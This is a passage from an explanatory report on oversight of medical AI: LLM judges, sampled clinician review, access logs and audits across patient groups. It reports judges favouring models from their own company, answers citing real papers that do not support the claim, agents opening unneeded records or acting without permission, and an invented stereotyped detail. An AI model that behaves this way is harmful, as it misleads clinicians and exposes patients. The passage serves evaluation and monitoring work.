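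LLM judges are sometimes stricter than clinicians, as in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), where they gave lower safety scores. In Afrasyab (2026), *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, four judges rated 66% to 84% of 50 sampled answers as handling missing information properly. Two independent clinicians put the figure at 52% and 70%, so the judges looked clearly too generous only when compared with the stricter clinician.

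That study also tested whether judges give higher scores to models from their own company. Across the four judges and four models, own-company scores were higher than each judge's general leniency would predict. For GPT-5.5, the advantage was large enough to affect which model appeared safest. The evidence is limited because the test compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings, and its p-value, about 0.04, is the lowest such a test can give.

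People also miss errors. The Stanford-led reviewers found that inappropriate answers were often subtle and slow to verify. Some of these answers cited real papers, with the correct authors and journals, that did not support the claim. A judge or clinician who checks only whether a reference exists would pass such an answer.

Testers can also measure a judge by planting errors in known places. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) sets out such a test for judges that assess agents. It compares correct records of an agent's work with copies containing a fault, including faults that leave the final answer unchanged. The same approach could test whether a judge notices that an agent opened a patient record it didn't need, which the answer wouldn't show.

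### Monitoring a model in use

A test done before launch can become outdated when the maker updates the model. In the Stanford-led exercise, 81 of the 376 prompts produced an appropriate answer from GPT-3.5 but an inappropriate one from at least one newer version. The published costs of DAS's main tests add up to roughly $33 to $42 per model, not counting the open-ended cases, so a hospital could afford to run similar tests after every update. The hospital also has to monitor real use to learn about failures in its own care.

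| Method | Contextual leakage | Discrimination | Out-of-scope advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician reads one output | Visible if the clinician knows who will receive it | Usually invisible | Visible if the clinician knows the tool's intended use |
| Sampled review | Can give a rate | Only if reviewers compare similar patients | Can give a rate |
| Outcomes by group | Little help | Can reveal a gap, given enough patients | Little help |
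| Access logs | Reveal unnecessary access to records | Little help | Reveal actions the agent had no permission to take |
| Incident reports | Only what someone noticed | Rarely | Only what someone noticed |

In a sampled review, clinicians read a random selection of outputs. The sample must be large to catch rare failures. If one letter in 500 contains a leak, a review of 100 letters has an 18% chance of including at least one leak, and a review of 1,200 has a 91% chance.

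A hospital can use a program to pick out suspicious letters for staff to read, but staff also have to check some of the letters it doesn't flag. Suppose the program flags 50 of 2,050 letters. Staff read all 50 and find 20 leaks, then read a random 200 of the other 2,000 and find one. That suggests about ten leaks among the 2,000, so the best estimate is 30 leaks in total, of which the program caught two-thirds. This estimate is rough, because finding one leak in 200 letters is compatible with up to about 55 in the 2,000. If staff had read only the flagged letters, they would have had no evidence that the program missed any leaks.

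Access logs can show what an agent opened, but not whether it passed details from the correct chart to someone who should not have seen them. Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but the number of reports is not a failure rate. It may rise because a tool has got worse or because staff have learned to recognise its mistakes.

Hospitals' experience in 2025 and 2026 illustrates what each method can find. Duke analysed staff prompts and learned that staff were using Scout for assessments. It found the misread doses by having clinicians review summaries. Weill Cornell took about three months to discover its staff's uploads, which suggests that ordinary monitoring can miss the use of outside tools. None of these findings gives a rate of contextual leakage or compares the care of different patient groups.

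Comparing patient groups is the hardest part of monitoring. A clinician may notice an openly stereotyped sentence, as when GPT-4 invented a job as a computer programmer for a patient from China in a Stanford-led test. But most unequal advice looks reasonable on its own, so the hospital has to compare many patients to find it. If 10% of one group and 12% of another return to the emergency department after using a chatbot, the hospital would need about 3,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

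A small practice like Mrs Bailey's will never have that many patients with painful shoulders. It could instead run a counterfactual audit of the ethnicity field on a few hundred past visits, or ask the scribe's maker to run one across all its customers. Repeating the audit after each update would show whether the advice still depended on that field, but not whether any patient had been harmed.
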